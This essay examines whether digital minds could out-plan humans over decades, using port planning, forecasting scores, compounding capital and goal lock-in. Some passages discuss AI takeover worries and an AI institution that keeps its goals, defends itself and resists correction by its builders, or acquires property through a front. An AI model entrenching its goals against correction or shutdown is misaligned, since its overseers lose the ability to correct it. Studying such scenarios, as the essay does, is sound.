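# Could a digital mind out-plan humans over long timescales?

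## What the question asks

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware, whether an AI system or an emulation of a human brain. Some writers expect such minds to make better long-term decisions than people, because people die, tire and discount the distant future. Others reply that looking further ahead would not be worthwhile, because the world is too chaotic and too much of it is missing from any model. The question concerns decisions such as where to build a port. It can take fifty years to learn whether such a choice was sound.

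In the late 1950s and early 1960s, New York spent the equivalent of billions of today's dollars rebuilding its piers. The new piers did not suit container ships, which were about to take over the trade, and the city also had too little rail capacity and too many trucks on its streets. Across the Hudson, planners had intended Port Elizabeth for containers from the beginning. Orszag reports in *One Book Explains the Rise of Globalization* that over 75% of the cargo entering the New York area in 1960 arrived in Manhattan or Brooklyn, but by 1970 almost two-thirds came through New Jersey. One four-pier terminal, rebuilt at great expense in 1963, was effectively unusable by the mid-1970s and is now a sports complex. City officials fought hard to keep the ship lines, and the historian Marc Levinson calls the effect of losing them "devastating" in *Container Shipping and the Decline of New York*.

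Singapore made the opposite bet in 1969, when it decided to build a container terminal while demand on the route between Europe and the Far East was still uncertain. The terminal opened in 1972, and ten years later Singapore overtook Rotterdam as the world's busiest port. The Centre for Liveable Cities' *Box Story* credits foresight for this, but the Centre is a Singapore government body writing long after the bet succeeded, and one success isn't enough to tell foresight from luck.

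The same government made another such choice in 2012, when it decided to move its container terminals to one new site, Tuas, by the 2040s. Iswaran (2021), in *Remarks by Minister for Transport Mr S Iswaran*, put the site at 1,337 hectares and its yearly capacity at 65 million standard twenty-foot containers, 50% more than the port could then handle. The plan puts the port at least five metres above mean sea level, in case the sea rises. So the planners in 2012 had to make assumptions about shipping, automation and the climate in the 2060s.

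A planner in 2012 that would still be running in 2062 would not be tempted to favour projects that finish before it retires. It could remember for fifty years why it chose Tuas, and might notice sooner when one of its reasons stopped holding. But lasting until 2062 would not help it know, in 2012, what 2062 would be like.

### Endurance, patience and foresight

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, used "digital mind" broadly, for any mind that runs on a computer. This covers uploads, which are human minds moved into software, and artificial general intelligence that engineers build on other principles. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, focused on a narrower group, machine minds with conscious experiences, because they were writing about the moral claims such minds might have. The broad sense is more useful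 for questions about planning, because planning tasks such as choosing a site for a port do not obviously require consciousness.

Arguments about long-lived planners often run together three properties:

- Endurance: the planner does not die or tire.
- Patience: the planner gives weight to distant outcomes.
- Foresight: the planner predicts well, and this includes predicting what would follow from each action open to it.

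Not dying and not tiring are separable. Sotala lists procrastination, boredom, mental fatigue and burnout as human problems that a digital mind might escape, and describes a method that Carl Shulman had proposed for uploads: save a copy while the upload is rested, delete the running version when it tires, and restart from the saved copy. This deals with tiredness but discards whatever the deleted version had learned since the save, so a planner that relied on the method for fifty years would need another way to remember.

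A digital mind that does not age may still have a short life. Shulman and Bostrom point out that software is quick to replace, and that economic pressure could push owners to erase "obsolete" minds and run more productive ones on the same hardware. Such minds would have "long potential lifespans yet very short default life expectancies". An ageless system that its owner replaces every few years has less endurance than a healthy civil servant. Endurance depends on the hazard rate, the chance per year that an agent's run ends through death, shutdown or replacement. At a steady 2% a year, the chance of lasting fifty years is about 36% (0.98^50). At 10% a year, it is about 0.5%.

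The standard measure of patience is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which an agent gives less weight to later outcomes. An agent with discount rate *r* multiplies the weight of an outcome *n* years away by 1/(1 + *r*)ⁿ. At a rate of 3%, an outcome fifty years away gets about 23% of the weight it would have today. At 7% it gets about 3%, and at zero it gets full weight.

An agent's planning horizon is how far ahead it considers consequences when it chooses. Ports typically prepare strategic plans every three to five years and master plans with horizons of ten to thirty years, according to Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Port Planning and Development*. A port authority with a thirty-year horizon gives no weight to consequences in year fifty, however low its discount rate. A long horizon also does not make a plan accurate.

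Foresight is hard to check because it includes predicting what would happen under different actions. Singapore's planners needed to know how much trade would come if the port moved to Tuas and how much would come if it stayed where it was, but they can observe only one of those figures.

A Swedish forest shows patience without the other two. After the Napoleonic Wars Sweden had lost Swedish Pomerania and the oak woods there, and the crown set about growing its own timber for warships on Visingsö, an island in Lake Vättern. The Swedish Armed Forces' *The Navy celebrates its 500th anniversary* dates the planting to 1832 and counts more than 300,000 trees. In 1975 the head of the navy received word that the first oaks were ready. The navy declined them, as *Visingsö’s Oak Forest* records, because it no longer built warships from oak. The officials of the 1830s had no prospect of living to see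 the harvest and planted anyway, so they were patient. They did not endure, and they were wrong about ships. The Swedish state did endure, for the full 143 years, and its endurance did nothing to correct the forecast. (The wood has found other uses, among them flooring and whisky barrels, but those were not what the crown wanted it for.)

Foresight can also occur alone. A property dealer in 1956 might correctly predict that containers will empty the Manhattan docks within twenty years, sell some waterfront warehouses that month, and then retire. The forecast reaches decades ahead, but the dealer cares only about the sale and will not be in business when the docks close. A program that assigns ships to berths could have endurance alone. It might run for fifty years without a pause, each night minimising that night's waiting time. It would need no predictions beyond the next tide and would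 give no weight to the next year.

A calculation shows how each property affects a decision. Suppose a site fit for containers costs $100 million more than an ordinary one. It will bring in an extra $1 billion in year fifty if container shipping becomes dominant, and nothing extra otherwise.

- A planner who puts the chance at 80% and discounts at 3% values the payoff at 1,000 × 0.8 × 0.228, or about $182 million, and builds.
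- With a discount rate of 7% the same payoff is worth about $27 million, and the planner does not build.
- With the rate back at 3% but the chance put at 40%, it is worth about $91 million. Again the planner does not build.
- Suppose the chance is 80% and the rate 3%, but the scheme pays only if the same planner stays to finish it, and the planner's hazard rate is 2% a year. The value falls to about $66 million.

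The three refusals look the same from outside, but not all are mistakes. The planner who discounts at 7% chose correctly given its goals, as did the one who probably won't be there to finish. Only the planner who estimated the chance at 40% made an error, if the true chance was 80%.

### Better than which humans?

A digital mind has a decision-making advantage if it reliably chooses actions that turn out better, by its own goals, than those a specified human rival would choose. "Reliably" rules out a single lucky choice. The rival has to be specified because there are at least three candidates, which differ a good deal in strength.

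The weakest human planner to compare against is a single person. Lui Tuck Yew announced the plan for the Tuas port in 2012 as Singapore's transport minister and left the post in 2015. S. Iswaran was minister when the first phase of land reclamation finished in 2021, and the port will not be complete until the 2040s. A single official is unlikely to see such a project through, but a planner that lasted for decades could.

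A long-lived institution is harder to out-plan. The Maritime and Port Authority of Singapore turned 25 in 2021, and the plan has passed from one minister to the next without stopping. The work is divided into four phases, which gives later officials some room to adjust earlier decisions. Institutions lose knowledge and reverse decisions for bad reasons, so a digital mind might still do better, but its longevity would be much less of an advantage. The New York case also suggests that longevity isn't enough. The city government was centuries old when it rebuilt the piers, but it lacked a correct view of how ships would carry cargo, and perhaps also a site with room for trucks and trains.

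The third rival is a group of people assisted by short-horizon AI, which does work that others can judge soon after it is done, such as code or a bridge design. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over by playing…*, treat this as the comparison that matters. The Singapore authority is already developing an AI-enabled system to manage vessel traffic, and its staff can tell within days whether such a system works. A long-horizon AI sets and pursues strategies whose success shows only after years. It might out-plan an unaided minister but do no better than a port authority whose engineers and analysts used AI for everything they could check.

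### How to score a forecast

Of the three properties, only foresight has an established scoring method. A forecaster states the probability, say 80%, that an event anyone can verify will happen by a certain date, rather than just predicting that containers will win. One outcome can't show that the 80% was wrong, but over many forecasts, events to which a good forecaster gives an 80% chance should happen about four times in five.

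Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed the usual score for probability forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He worried that existing scoring systems gave forecasters a reason to hedge, or to announce something other than what they believed. In the version most common today, the score for one forecast is (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the average over all forecasts, and lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.2² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

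| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Average score if the true chance is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The last column shows why forecasters have no incentive to bluff under this score. When the true chance is 80%, a forecaster who says 80% averages 0.16, and the timid and overconfident answers both do worse. In general, if the true chance is *p* and the forecast is *f*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*², which is smallest when *f* equals *p*.

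Brier scores from different sources can't always be compared directly, because some use a different scale. Brier's original formula added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2 and gave scores twice as large as those above. The public forecasting site Good Judgment Open still uses this formula. In its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, a 70% forecast of something that then happens scores 0.18, compared with 0.09 under the common version.

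A score also means little without a baseline. In Brier's example of ten rain forecasts, the forecaster scored 0.19 on the doubled scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so someone who couldn't tell one occasion from another and said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. The forecaster's skill is the gap between the two scores, since the 0.19 alone could reflect weather that was easy to predict.

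Superforecasters, people whose records place them among the most accurate in large forecasting tournaments, give a sense of what good forecasting looks like. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) reports that in early 2026 they had a Brier score of 0.086 on ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasting. A forecaster who always gave a 71% chance to events that went on to happen and 29% to events that did not would get about the same score. The figure is adjusted for question difficulty and should not be compared with scores from other question sets.

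The method has two gaps for the port planner. It only scores predictions of what did happen, so it can't score a belief about what would have happened at the other site. It also can't score a forecast until the outcome is known. A fifty-year forecast made in 1969 could not be scored until 2019, after most of the people who might have learned from the result had retired.

### Where the two sides part

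Those who expect a decision-making advantage, among them readers persuaded by the philosopher Nick Bostrom's list of digital minds' strengths, and those who expect any advantage to fade with distance disagree on these points:

1. Whether people are short-sighted because they die. If something else makes them so, a mind that did not die would not be patient for that reason alone.
2. How much fatigue and scarce thinking time cost human planners, and whether digital minds in fact stay reliable over long tasks.
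3. When looking further ahead improves a decision, and when a planner does as well by looking a short way ahead and revising often.
4. What chaos rules out. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially, and better reasoning may buy only a little more range.
5. How much of the long run depends on changes that no model contains beforehand, like the end of the oak warship for the planters of the 1830s.
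6. How accurate human forecasts have been over years and decades, which sets the mark a digital mind would have to beat.
7. Whether AI forecasters can match or beat the best human ones, and whether results on questions that resolve within months carry over to questions that take decades.

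## The case for an advantage

At its strongest, the case that a digital mind would out-plan people has seven premises:

1. A digital mind can run for decades or centuries without tiring or ageing.
2. It can keep its memories and its goals intact for all that time.
3. It can think faster than a person, and can run as many copies that pool what they learn.
4. It gives substantial weight to distant outcomes.
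5. Nobody shuts it down, replaces it or takes away what it has built up.
6. Some actions that a planner can identify today pay off decades later, by enough to justify the wait.
7. The human rival can't take those actions, or won't.

If all seven are true, the digital mind will reliably choose actions that serve its own goals better over long timescales than those the human rival would choose.

The first three premises are about hardware and software. The fourth is about goals, since a digital mind could discount the future at 7% a year or not at all. The last three, on interference, payoffs and rivals, are about the world, and better computers alone would not make them true.

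The best-known lists of digital advantages mostly support the premises about hardware. They give less support to the premise that a digital mind could predict well enough to find actions that are worth the wait. Two arguments for an advantage require much less prediction. One relies on compound interest, and the other on holding the same goal for a very long time.

### What hardware and software offer

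Nick Bostrom listed ten advantages of digital minds in *Superintelligence* (2014), and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the passage. Five concern hardware: the speed of computing elements, the speed of communication between them, their number, storage capacity, and a mixed group that includes reliability and lifespan. The other five concern software: editing, copying, coordinating goals, sharing memories, and adding new mental modules for subjects such as engineering or business strategy.

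Endurance and lifespan matter most to a long-term planner. Bostrom writes that brains tire after a few hours of work and start to decay permanently after a few decades, while microprocessors have neither limitation. Microprocessors do fail eventually, but software can move to a new machine with nothing lost, so a digital mind can last as long as somebody keeps copying it. The program may still become unreliable during a long task, even though its processor doesn't tire.

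According to Bostrom, neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern microprocessor completes about two billion cycles, which is seven orders of magnitude more. Anything a brain does in under a second can involve at most about a hundred steps in sequence. Even small differences in speed add up. Sotala points out that a mind that thinks 10% faster than its rival gains more than a month of extra thinking every year. A planner with a deadline could use that month to examine more options, but it would not see the results of its plan any sooner. A mind running a thousand times faster than the planners of the Tuas port would still have to wait until the 2060s to find out whether the port was in the right place.

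Speed might make a mind less patient. If a mind experiences ten years in every calendar year and discounts by 1% for each year it experiences, it discounts by about 10.5% per calendar year (1.01¹⁰ ≈ 1.105). It then gives an outcome fifty calendar years away less than 1% of full weight. In *Long Views Are Coming* (Overcoming Bias), the economist Robin Hanson writes that in a society of "ems", or emulated human brains, the slower ones would naturally take longer views, so they could have charge of long-term choices.

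Long projects lose knowledge when the people running them change, and sharing memories would reduce that loss. Singapore's transport ministers could leave their successors files, but not their memories. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of an AI program that synchronise their databases, so that each knows everything any of them learned in the past hour. This requires a standard format for memories, which he doesn't expect the first brain emulations to have.

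Copying a digital mind is also far cheaper than raising and training a person. Sotala cites estimates that raising a child in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years, and people need two or three decades before they do productive work. Another copy of a digital mind needs only hardware. Because the copies can share a goal, they would avoid much of the bargaining and free-riding that slow human groups. But they would also repeat each other's mistakes. If a hundred port planners copied from one mind all expect ships to stop growing, their agreement provides little more evidence than one planner's opinion.

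The remaining items on Bostrom's list are about how much a mind can consider at once and how easily it can change. Human working memory holds four or five chunks of information, and a larger working memory might let a mind grasp relationships that people can only work out laboriously. An electronic brain could also be very large. Nerve signals travel at 120 metres a second or less, so a brain must be smaller than about a ninth of a cubic metre for a signal to cross it and return within ten milliseconds. A signal travelling at the speed of light could do the same in a brain as big as a dwarf planet.

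More computing elements do not always mean faster thought. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, a formula for the speed-up from spreading a program over several processors. If a fraction *f* of the work can run in parallel, then *n* processors speed it up by a factor of 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*). When 90% of the work is parallel, a thousand processors make the program 9.9 times faster, and a million make it just under ten times faster. The extra processors can, however, handle a bigger problem in more detail. For a port planner, that might mean simulating every berth rather than a typical one.

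Better algorithms have sometimes improved performance more than better hardware has. Sotala cites a report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, in which performance on a benchmark production-planning model improved 43 million-fold between 1988 and 2003. Hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms a factor of about 43,000. A digital mind could install an improvement like that in itself as soon as it appeared. But the objective and constraints of a production-planning model are specified in advance, and the officials who rebuilt New York's piers had no such specification to work from. Sotala says a specialised mental module is efficient to the extent that its subject has regularities to exploit, so a module for fifty-year strategy would be useful only if such strategy has enough regularities.

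Sotala also lists human handicaps, some of which directly affect forecasting. People faced with a hard question tend to answer an easier one instead. Asked how much a company will grow over the next five years, they may answer how fast it has grown so far and overlook reasons the growth might stop. They may also overrate their own chances because confidence attracts allies, which is a problem when they are planning a project such as a port. Sotala suggested in 2012 that an artificial general intelligence might never have such biases. That is less obvious for AI systems that learn from human writing, as the leading ones now do.

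Organisations overcome some of these handicaps. They can add people, which lets them do more thinking in parallel but not think through sequential steps any faster, and they can use peer review to catch errors. But they are prone to groupthink, and small interest groups can divert them from their original goals. Sotala regards such diversion, along with the inefficiency of large organisations, as possibly their biggest shortcoming compared with digital minds. If so, a digital mind's advantage over a port authority would come more from keeping to its goals than from living longer.

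### Compounding

An investor who never has to retire can get ahead by waiting. Suppose two investors each start with $1 million and earn 5% a year after inflation. The patient one spends 1% of its capital each year and reinvests the rest of its return, so its wealth grows at 4% a year, while the impatient one spends 3% and grows at 2%.

| Years | Patient investor | Impatient investor | Patient investor's share of the total |
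|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $7.1 million | $2.7 million | 73% |
| 100 | $50.5 million | $7.2 million | 87% |
| 200 | $2,551 million | $52.5 million | 98% |

After 200 years, the patient investor has about 49 times as much money as the one who spends more. If the patient investor had started with only $21,000 and the other with $1 million, the patient one would still have caught up by then. They hold the same investments and don't need to make different predictions, so the whole gap comes from how much each one spends.

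The economic theory behind this dates to 1928, when the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey suggested that if people differed in how heavily they discounted the future, the thrifty would end up with the wealth and everyone else would live at subsistence level. Robert Becker proved a version of this in 1980. In his model, a household saves when the interest rate is above its discount rate and runs down its wealth when it is below. As savers accumulate capital, capital becomes less scarce and the interest rate falls. It settles at the discount rate of the most patient household, which then keeps its wealth constant. Every other household has a higher discount rate, so it spends until it owns nothing and lives on its wages.

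The proof depends on several assumptions:

- Households live forever, or care about their heirs as much as about themselves.
- Each household's discount rate stays the same.
- Nobody can borrow against future wages.
- Everyone earns the same return, with no uncertainty.
- No government taxes capital or confiscates it.

Even when the assumptions hold, the less patient households still have their wages, which have so far made up most of income. Capital's share in developed countries has historically been between 20% and 40%. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell argues that full automation would change this. While production needs workers, each extra machine is worth less than the last, because there are only so many workers to use it. Accumulating capital therefore lowers interest rates and raises wages, which has kept it from concentrating income without limit. Once machines can do all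 the work, Trammell expects capital's share of income to rise towards 100%. The economy would then belong to those who start richest, save most, and invest in a way that balances growth against the risk of losing everything. They would also have to bind themselves and their heirs to that policy, and Trammell notes that AI agents may be able to make commitments much more easily than people can.

Philip Trammell had earlier made a case for patience to charitable donors. In *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to…* (2020), an interview with Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, he explained why a patient investor should expect to gain on everyone else. Most people prefer a benefit now to the same benefit later, so they will lend or invest only if the interest rate compensates them for waiting. Someone who doesn't mind waiting earns the same interest. At a 5% return,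 $1,000 would become about $17 million in 200 years. Much of that would reflect general economic growth, so the investor's share of world wealth is a better measure of the advantage. If the investor's wealth grows two percentage points faster than the world's, that share rises about 52-fold over the same period.

A hundred-year lease on land costs about 90% as much as owning the land outright, according to Trammell, so the right to the land from year 100 onwards costs only about 10%. This implies that buyers discount distant rents about 2.3% a year faster than the rents grow. If the same rate applied over the following century, the right to the land from year 200 onwards would cost about 1% of today's price for outright ownership. A planner who wanted a harbour site in the 23rd century could then buy the right to it now for very little, without knowing what kind of ship would use it.

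Trammell's *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2021) models funders who care about the same cause but discount the future at different rates. In the simplest versions, the patient funder spends nothing early on and the impatient one spends nothing later. The smaller the patient funder's share of the money, the more it gains from acting on its patience rather than on a higher discount rate. This helps a patient digital mind that starts with little, although it might have to go a century without visible action.

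In *Long Views Are Coming*, Hanson argues that if competition continues for long enough, it should eventually produce units that care about the distant future and can plan for it, and that these should come to dominate. He describes how plans have slowly grown longer. Animals' brains developed to plan over short parts of a chase, farmers learned to save grain for the winter and the spring sowing, and modern organisations manage modest plans over a few years. Hanson concedes that a long life isn't enough, because "even immortals can prioritize the short run". He also sees a problem with incentives, because someone can have a comfortable career selling a fifty-year plan and retire before it fails, whereas a failed five-year plan can wreck a career.

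Hanson gives some evidence against this himself. Nations and religions already outlive their members, so they should be able to buy future influence cheaply. In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, on Overcoming Bias, he asks why such alliances don't save more. They may be unable to control the people who will spend the money later, a problem digital minds might solve. But digital minds would do less well if high returns aren't available over centuries because someone usually takes the money.

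### Taxation, confiscation and war

The returns in the table assume that nothing happens to the fund for 200 years. Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that, in a quick survey of foundations and other institutions meant to last, very roughly half a percent a year lost their assets or drifted from their purposes. At that rate, about 37% of funds would survive 200 years in their original form, and the patient investor's $2,551 million would have an expected value of about $936 million. If the risk is 2% a year and falls only on the patient investor, perhaps because its fund is large and conspicuous, the expected value drops to $45 million, which is less than the impatient investor has.

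Trammell called the half-percent estimate tentative, and the historical record can be read more pessimistically. He and the essayist Gwern argued about it in *Perhaps the many failed philanthropies were not meant to be permanent?*. Gwern pointed to temples, monasteries and waqfs (Islamic charitable endowments), most of which are gone even though their founders meant them to last forever. Trammell replied that these closures were not independent. If conquests come at a rate of half a percent a year and each one destroys every waqf in the region, any given waqf has a 0.7% chance of lasting a thousand years. But one conquest could destroy a billion small waqfs, and counting each as a separate failure would then put the survival rate below one in a billion.

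Trammell is right about the statistics, since a thousand closures in one conquest provide little more evidence about the yearly risk than one closure does. But the correlation also means that dividing a fund into many parts within one country would not protect it. An investor that held only Russian companies in 1900 would have lost everything after the revolution of 1917, however many companies it had chosen. So this route does require one kind of prediction, about which governments will respect property, unless the investor can spread its holdings across many countries.

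Funds can also lose value without being confiscated. Gwern cites the estate of Wellington R. Burt, which trustees invested in the United States during almost a century of extraordinary economic growth. The estate paid out little and suffered no scandal, yet it shrank from about $400 million to about $100 million, adjusted for inflation. A digital trustee might have done better, but so would a human trustee who bought and held a broad range of shares.

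Taxes are the most likely obstacle in peacetime. A flat tax on both investors barely changes their relative positions, so to stop the patient one from pulling ahead, a government would have to tax large fortunes more heavily or force their owners to spend. American foundations must already pay out 5% of their assets each year, which would stop the patient investor's fund from growing if it earned a 5% return. Trammell thinks foundations can largely get around the rule, and that it would have little effect in an automated economy with much higher returns. But he argues that a progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to limit inequality in such an economy, and that it would need international coordination because capital can move. Investors can also shift their holdings faster when returns are high. If an investor with equal holdings in two countries starts putting all new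 money in the one with lower taxes, it takes around a decade to have twice as much there as in the other at a 5% return, but no more than a year at a 100% return.

An AI system that belongs to a company accumulates property for that company, as Sotala notes, unless the law lets the system own things or it acts through a front. A university endowment can also hold the same shares as a digital mind for just as long. Compounding therefore gives a digital mind an advantage over a person who wants to spend the money before dying, but not over an institution willing to wait as long, unless the institution later changes what the money is for.

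### Keeping the same goal

The goals of institutions change over time. Medieval religious orders that took vows of poverty often had palaces 200 years later, as Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues. Reformers would then found a stricter branch, but the old order kept the money. A planner who expects its successors' goals to change has less reason to start a slow project. In the container site example, the risk that the planner would not be there to finish cut the value of the better site by almost two-thirds. A successor with exactly the same goal would finish the job just as well, so the loss disappears if the goal survives.

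Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence could make goals survive for a very long time. They start from the fact that computers can copy information exactly and correct errors in it. Suppose three machines each store the same bit, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of corrupting it in a given year. If the machines compare their copies every year and adopt the majority version, the bit is lost only if at least two machines corrupt it in the same year, which has a chance of about three in 100 million. With five machines, the chance is about one in 100 billion. Each further pair of machines reduces it again, so preserving a goal accurately takes very little storage.

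Storing a text is not enough to preserve a goal, because someone has to interpret the text. Courts still disagree about what the drafters of old constitutions meant, and the drafters can't answer. A digital institution could store whole minds alongside the text. In a new situation, it could start a copy of an original mind, explain what had changed and ask what the goal required. It could also test working copies against the originals and replace any that had drifted. It could survive a local disaster by keeping copies in many places.

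Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could competently pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, if it had enough power to defend itself against outside threats. Their claim is about technical feasibility, and they assume that engineers can give an AI system the intended goals. The institution would need very little foresight about particular events. It wouldn't have to know what the year 3000 will be like, as long as it still existed then, had the same goal, and could deal with whatever it found.

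Copies would protect the institution well against accidents. Suppose it keeps three, each with a 2% chance of destruction per year, and replaces any it loses at the end of the year. It disappears only if all three are destroyed in the same year. The chance of that is eight in a million each year, or about 0.04% over fifty years, compared with 64% for a single copy. But the calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, so it doesn't cover a decision by an owner or a government to shut the institution down, which would end all three.

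Rivals are a bigger difficulty. In Overcoming Bias' *Long Views Are Competitive*, Hanson observes that a firm with slightly higher costs than its competitors is fairly sure to survive the next year but much less likely to survive for decades. He argues that people who care about the distant future should therefore worry more than others about competition, and complains that they mostly debate what they want instead. Pursuing a fixed goal often adds a cost of this sort. If an institution earns 5% a year and spends 1% on its goal, a rival that starts at the same size and reinvests everything will be nearly seven times as large after 200 years, even if it is no cleverer.

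The lock-in argument deals with this by assuming that the institution is already dominant when the contest begins. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine an institution that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up and arm. That might work, but the argument then depends again on its premises about the world. Error correction can keep a goal intact inside a machine, but it doesn't make the great powers more likely to accept that goal or less likely to fall out later.

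The initial goal may also be faulty, in which case error correction preserves the fault. ScotsCare, a charity some 400 years old, helps poor Scots in London. Wiblin and Trammell suspected that its funds had outgrown the number of people who qualify, and Trammell said it was hard to know whether the founder cared specifically about Scots or had noticed a pressing problem of the time. The same doubt applies to the oaks on Visingsö. An official who wanted oak for warships should have kept planting, but one who wanted a strong navy should at some point have switched to steel.

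A stored copy of the founder could settle which of the two the founder meant, but it could not help if the founder was wrong about something deeper, such as whose welfare counts. An institution that faithfully pursued such a mistake would still count as succeeding, because a decision-making advantage is defined by the institution's own goals. Its builders or their descendants might think it was failing and have no way to correct it.

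The same safeguards can interfere with learning. One of Trammell's reasons for waiting is that later generations know more. For example, a donor two centuries ago could not have paid for antimalarial bed nets, because nobody knew about germs. An institution that resets its working minds to an old copy whenever they diverge has to distinguish changes in values from discoveries, or it will either discard what its members have learned or let their goals drift.

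## The case that the advantage fades with distance, and the replies

A long-lived planner could benefit from compound interest and error correction even if it predicts very little. Many people who expect digital minds to out-plan humans are thinking instead of strategies too intricate for any person to find. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in 2022 that such strategies would have little value. They accepted that AI systems would overtake people in software engineering, hacking, marketing and parts of science. They also assumed, for the sake of argument, that somebody could build an AI system that plans over several years, but they doubted it would have much advantage over people with good AI tools.

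They were responding to the fear that AI systems will take control of the world from humanity. They argued that systems with long-term goals could do this only if they were far more powerful, in several important fields, than systems without such goals. Otherwise people could defend themselves with short-horizon AI. If they are right, there is reason to doubt the last two premises of the case for an advantage, which are that some actions a planner can identify today pay off decades later and that human rivals can't or won't take them.

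### Short-term and long-term goals

Barak and Edelman classify goals as short-term or long-term by how soon others can judge the result, and they use the same test to separate short-horizon from long-horizon AI. Designing a bridge is short-term work, even though the bridge may stand for a century, because engineers can test whether the design will bear the load before anyone builds it. Picking shares to maximise next week's return is also short-term, while planning how to maximise a company's value over the next decade is long-term. The number of people involved matters too, because a long-term goal usually requires a planner to anticipate many others who are making their own plans.

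Designing a quay wall at Tuas would be short-term work by this definition, even though the wall has to last for decades. Deciding to move the whole port there was long-term work.

Occupations don't divide neatly into short-term and long-term work. One reader pointed out to Barak and Edelman that science depends on long programmes. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a possible proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, but nobody could be sure the outline was useful until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. Meanwhile, many chief executives are trying to have a good quarter, and many politicians to win the next election.

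### The AI adviser and the AI chief executive

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other is staffed entirely by AI, including the chief executive.

In the first firm, an AI adviser simulates the effects of a decision and explains how it would improve something people can measure. It might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The chief executive can follow the reasoning, make the decision, and check a year later whether market share rose.

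The AI chief executive picks a whole strategy. Its steps need not bring progress on any measure along the way, no short explanation shows why it should work, and the firm benefits only if it follows the strategy to the end. Barak and Edelman compare this to a chess program sacrificing its queen, where the only justification may be an enormous tree of moves and replies. A port authority run this way might have to close its most profitable terminal because of how shipping lines, rival ports and three governments would respond over the next fifteen years. If it abandoned the strategy in year eight, it would have given up the terminal for nothing.

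That trust is justified in chess because the rules are fixed and both players can see the whole board. Outside chess, a plan that depends on a long chain of expected responses is fragile. If it needs twenty expected responses in a row, and each has a 90% chance, the whole chain has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰). A planner can revise the plan when something unexpected happens, but then the first draft doesn't need to be so elaborate.

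Barak and Edelman also doubt that a company's board would trust an AI system blindly, given how much people disagree about human chief executives even in hindsight. Steve Jobs succeeded at Apple and failed at NeXT, a rather similar company. They can't rule out that an AI chief executive would simply have superhuman intuition, but they saw nothing in the successes of deep learning up to 2022 to support the idea. They think a great chief executive's intuition is often about which measure to prioritize, such as growth over profit, rather than about particular decisions.

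The two models leave out an intermediate case, in which an AI system recommends strategies that people can understand but chooses among them better than any person would. Barak and Edelman's partial answer is that checking an idea is usually easier than finding it. Quantum mechanics took thousands of years to discover, and universities now teach it to undergraduates. If an AI adviser can explain its best strategies, the firm with the human chief executive can use them too.

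### Returns that shrink with the horizon

The main argument is about forecasting, and Barak and Edelman illustrate it with a sketch, not a graph of data, of how error changes with how far ahead one forecasts. For the near future, error is low and a sophisticated model does much better than a simple one. Error then rises until it levels off at that of some simple rule, such as "expect the historical average". Beyond that point the sophisticated model is no better than the rule. The ability needed to forecast as well as possible also rises at first, since more distant events take more data and skill to predict, but it falls to the level needed to apply the simple rule once no one can do better than that rule.

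An example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a port's yearly traffic fluctuates around a fixed average, and four-fifths of any departure from the average carries over to the next year. Scale the units so that a forecaster who always predicts the average has a mean squared error of 1. The best possible forecaster, who knows this year's traffic exactly, then has an error of 1 − 0.8²ⁿ when predicting *n* years ahead. A weaker forecaster, who captures half of the predictable variance, has an error of 1 − 0.5 × 0.8²ⁿ.

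| Years ahead | Always predict the average | Weaker forecaster | Best possible forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

One year ahead, the best forecaster's error is little more than half the weaker forecaster's. Ten years ahead, their errors differ by less than 1%, and neither does noticeably better than someone who has only looked up the average.

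Barak and Edelman say that weather forecasting follows this pattern and that forecasting of whole economies seems to as well. They also cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises aspiring superforecasters to skip questions that a rule of thumb can answer and those on which even elaborate statistics do no better than chance, and to work on the ones in between. Barak and Edelman claim only that small differences at the start can have large effects later, not that companies and countries meet the mathematical definition of a chaotic system.

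### Whether the world settles down

The table assumes a fixed average to which traffic keeps returning. The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that the essay misapplied chaos theory, because much of what matters in the long run has no such average. In many chaotic systems, the possible states lie within a bounded region, and how often the system visits each part of that region in the long run doesn't depend on where it started. Knowledge of the starting state therefore eventually becomes useless. Wealth and technology have no such bound on the scale that matters to planners, and they have grown for a long time without settling into a fixed distribution. Physics must limit them eventually, but Kosoy thinks humanity is far enough from those limits that an AI system has ample room to plan better than people do.

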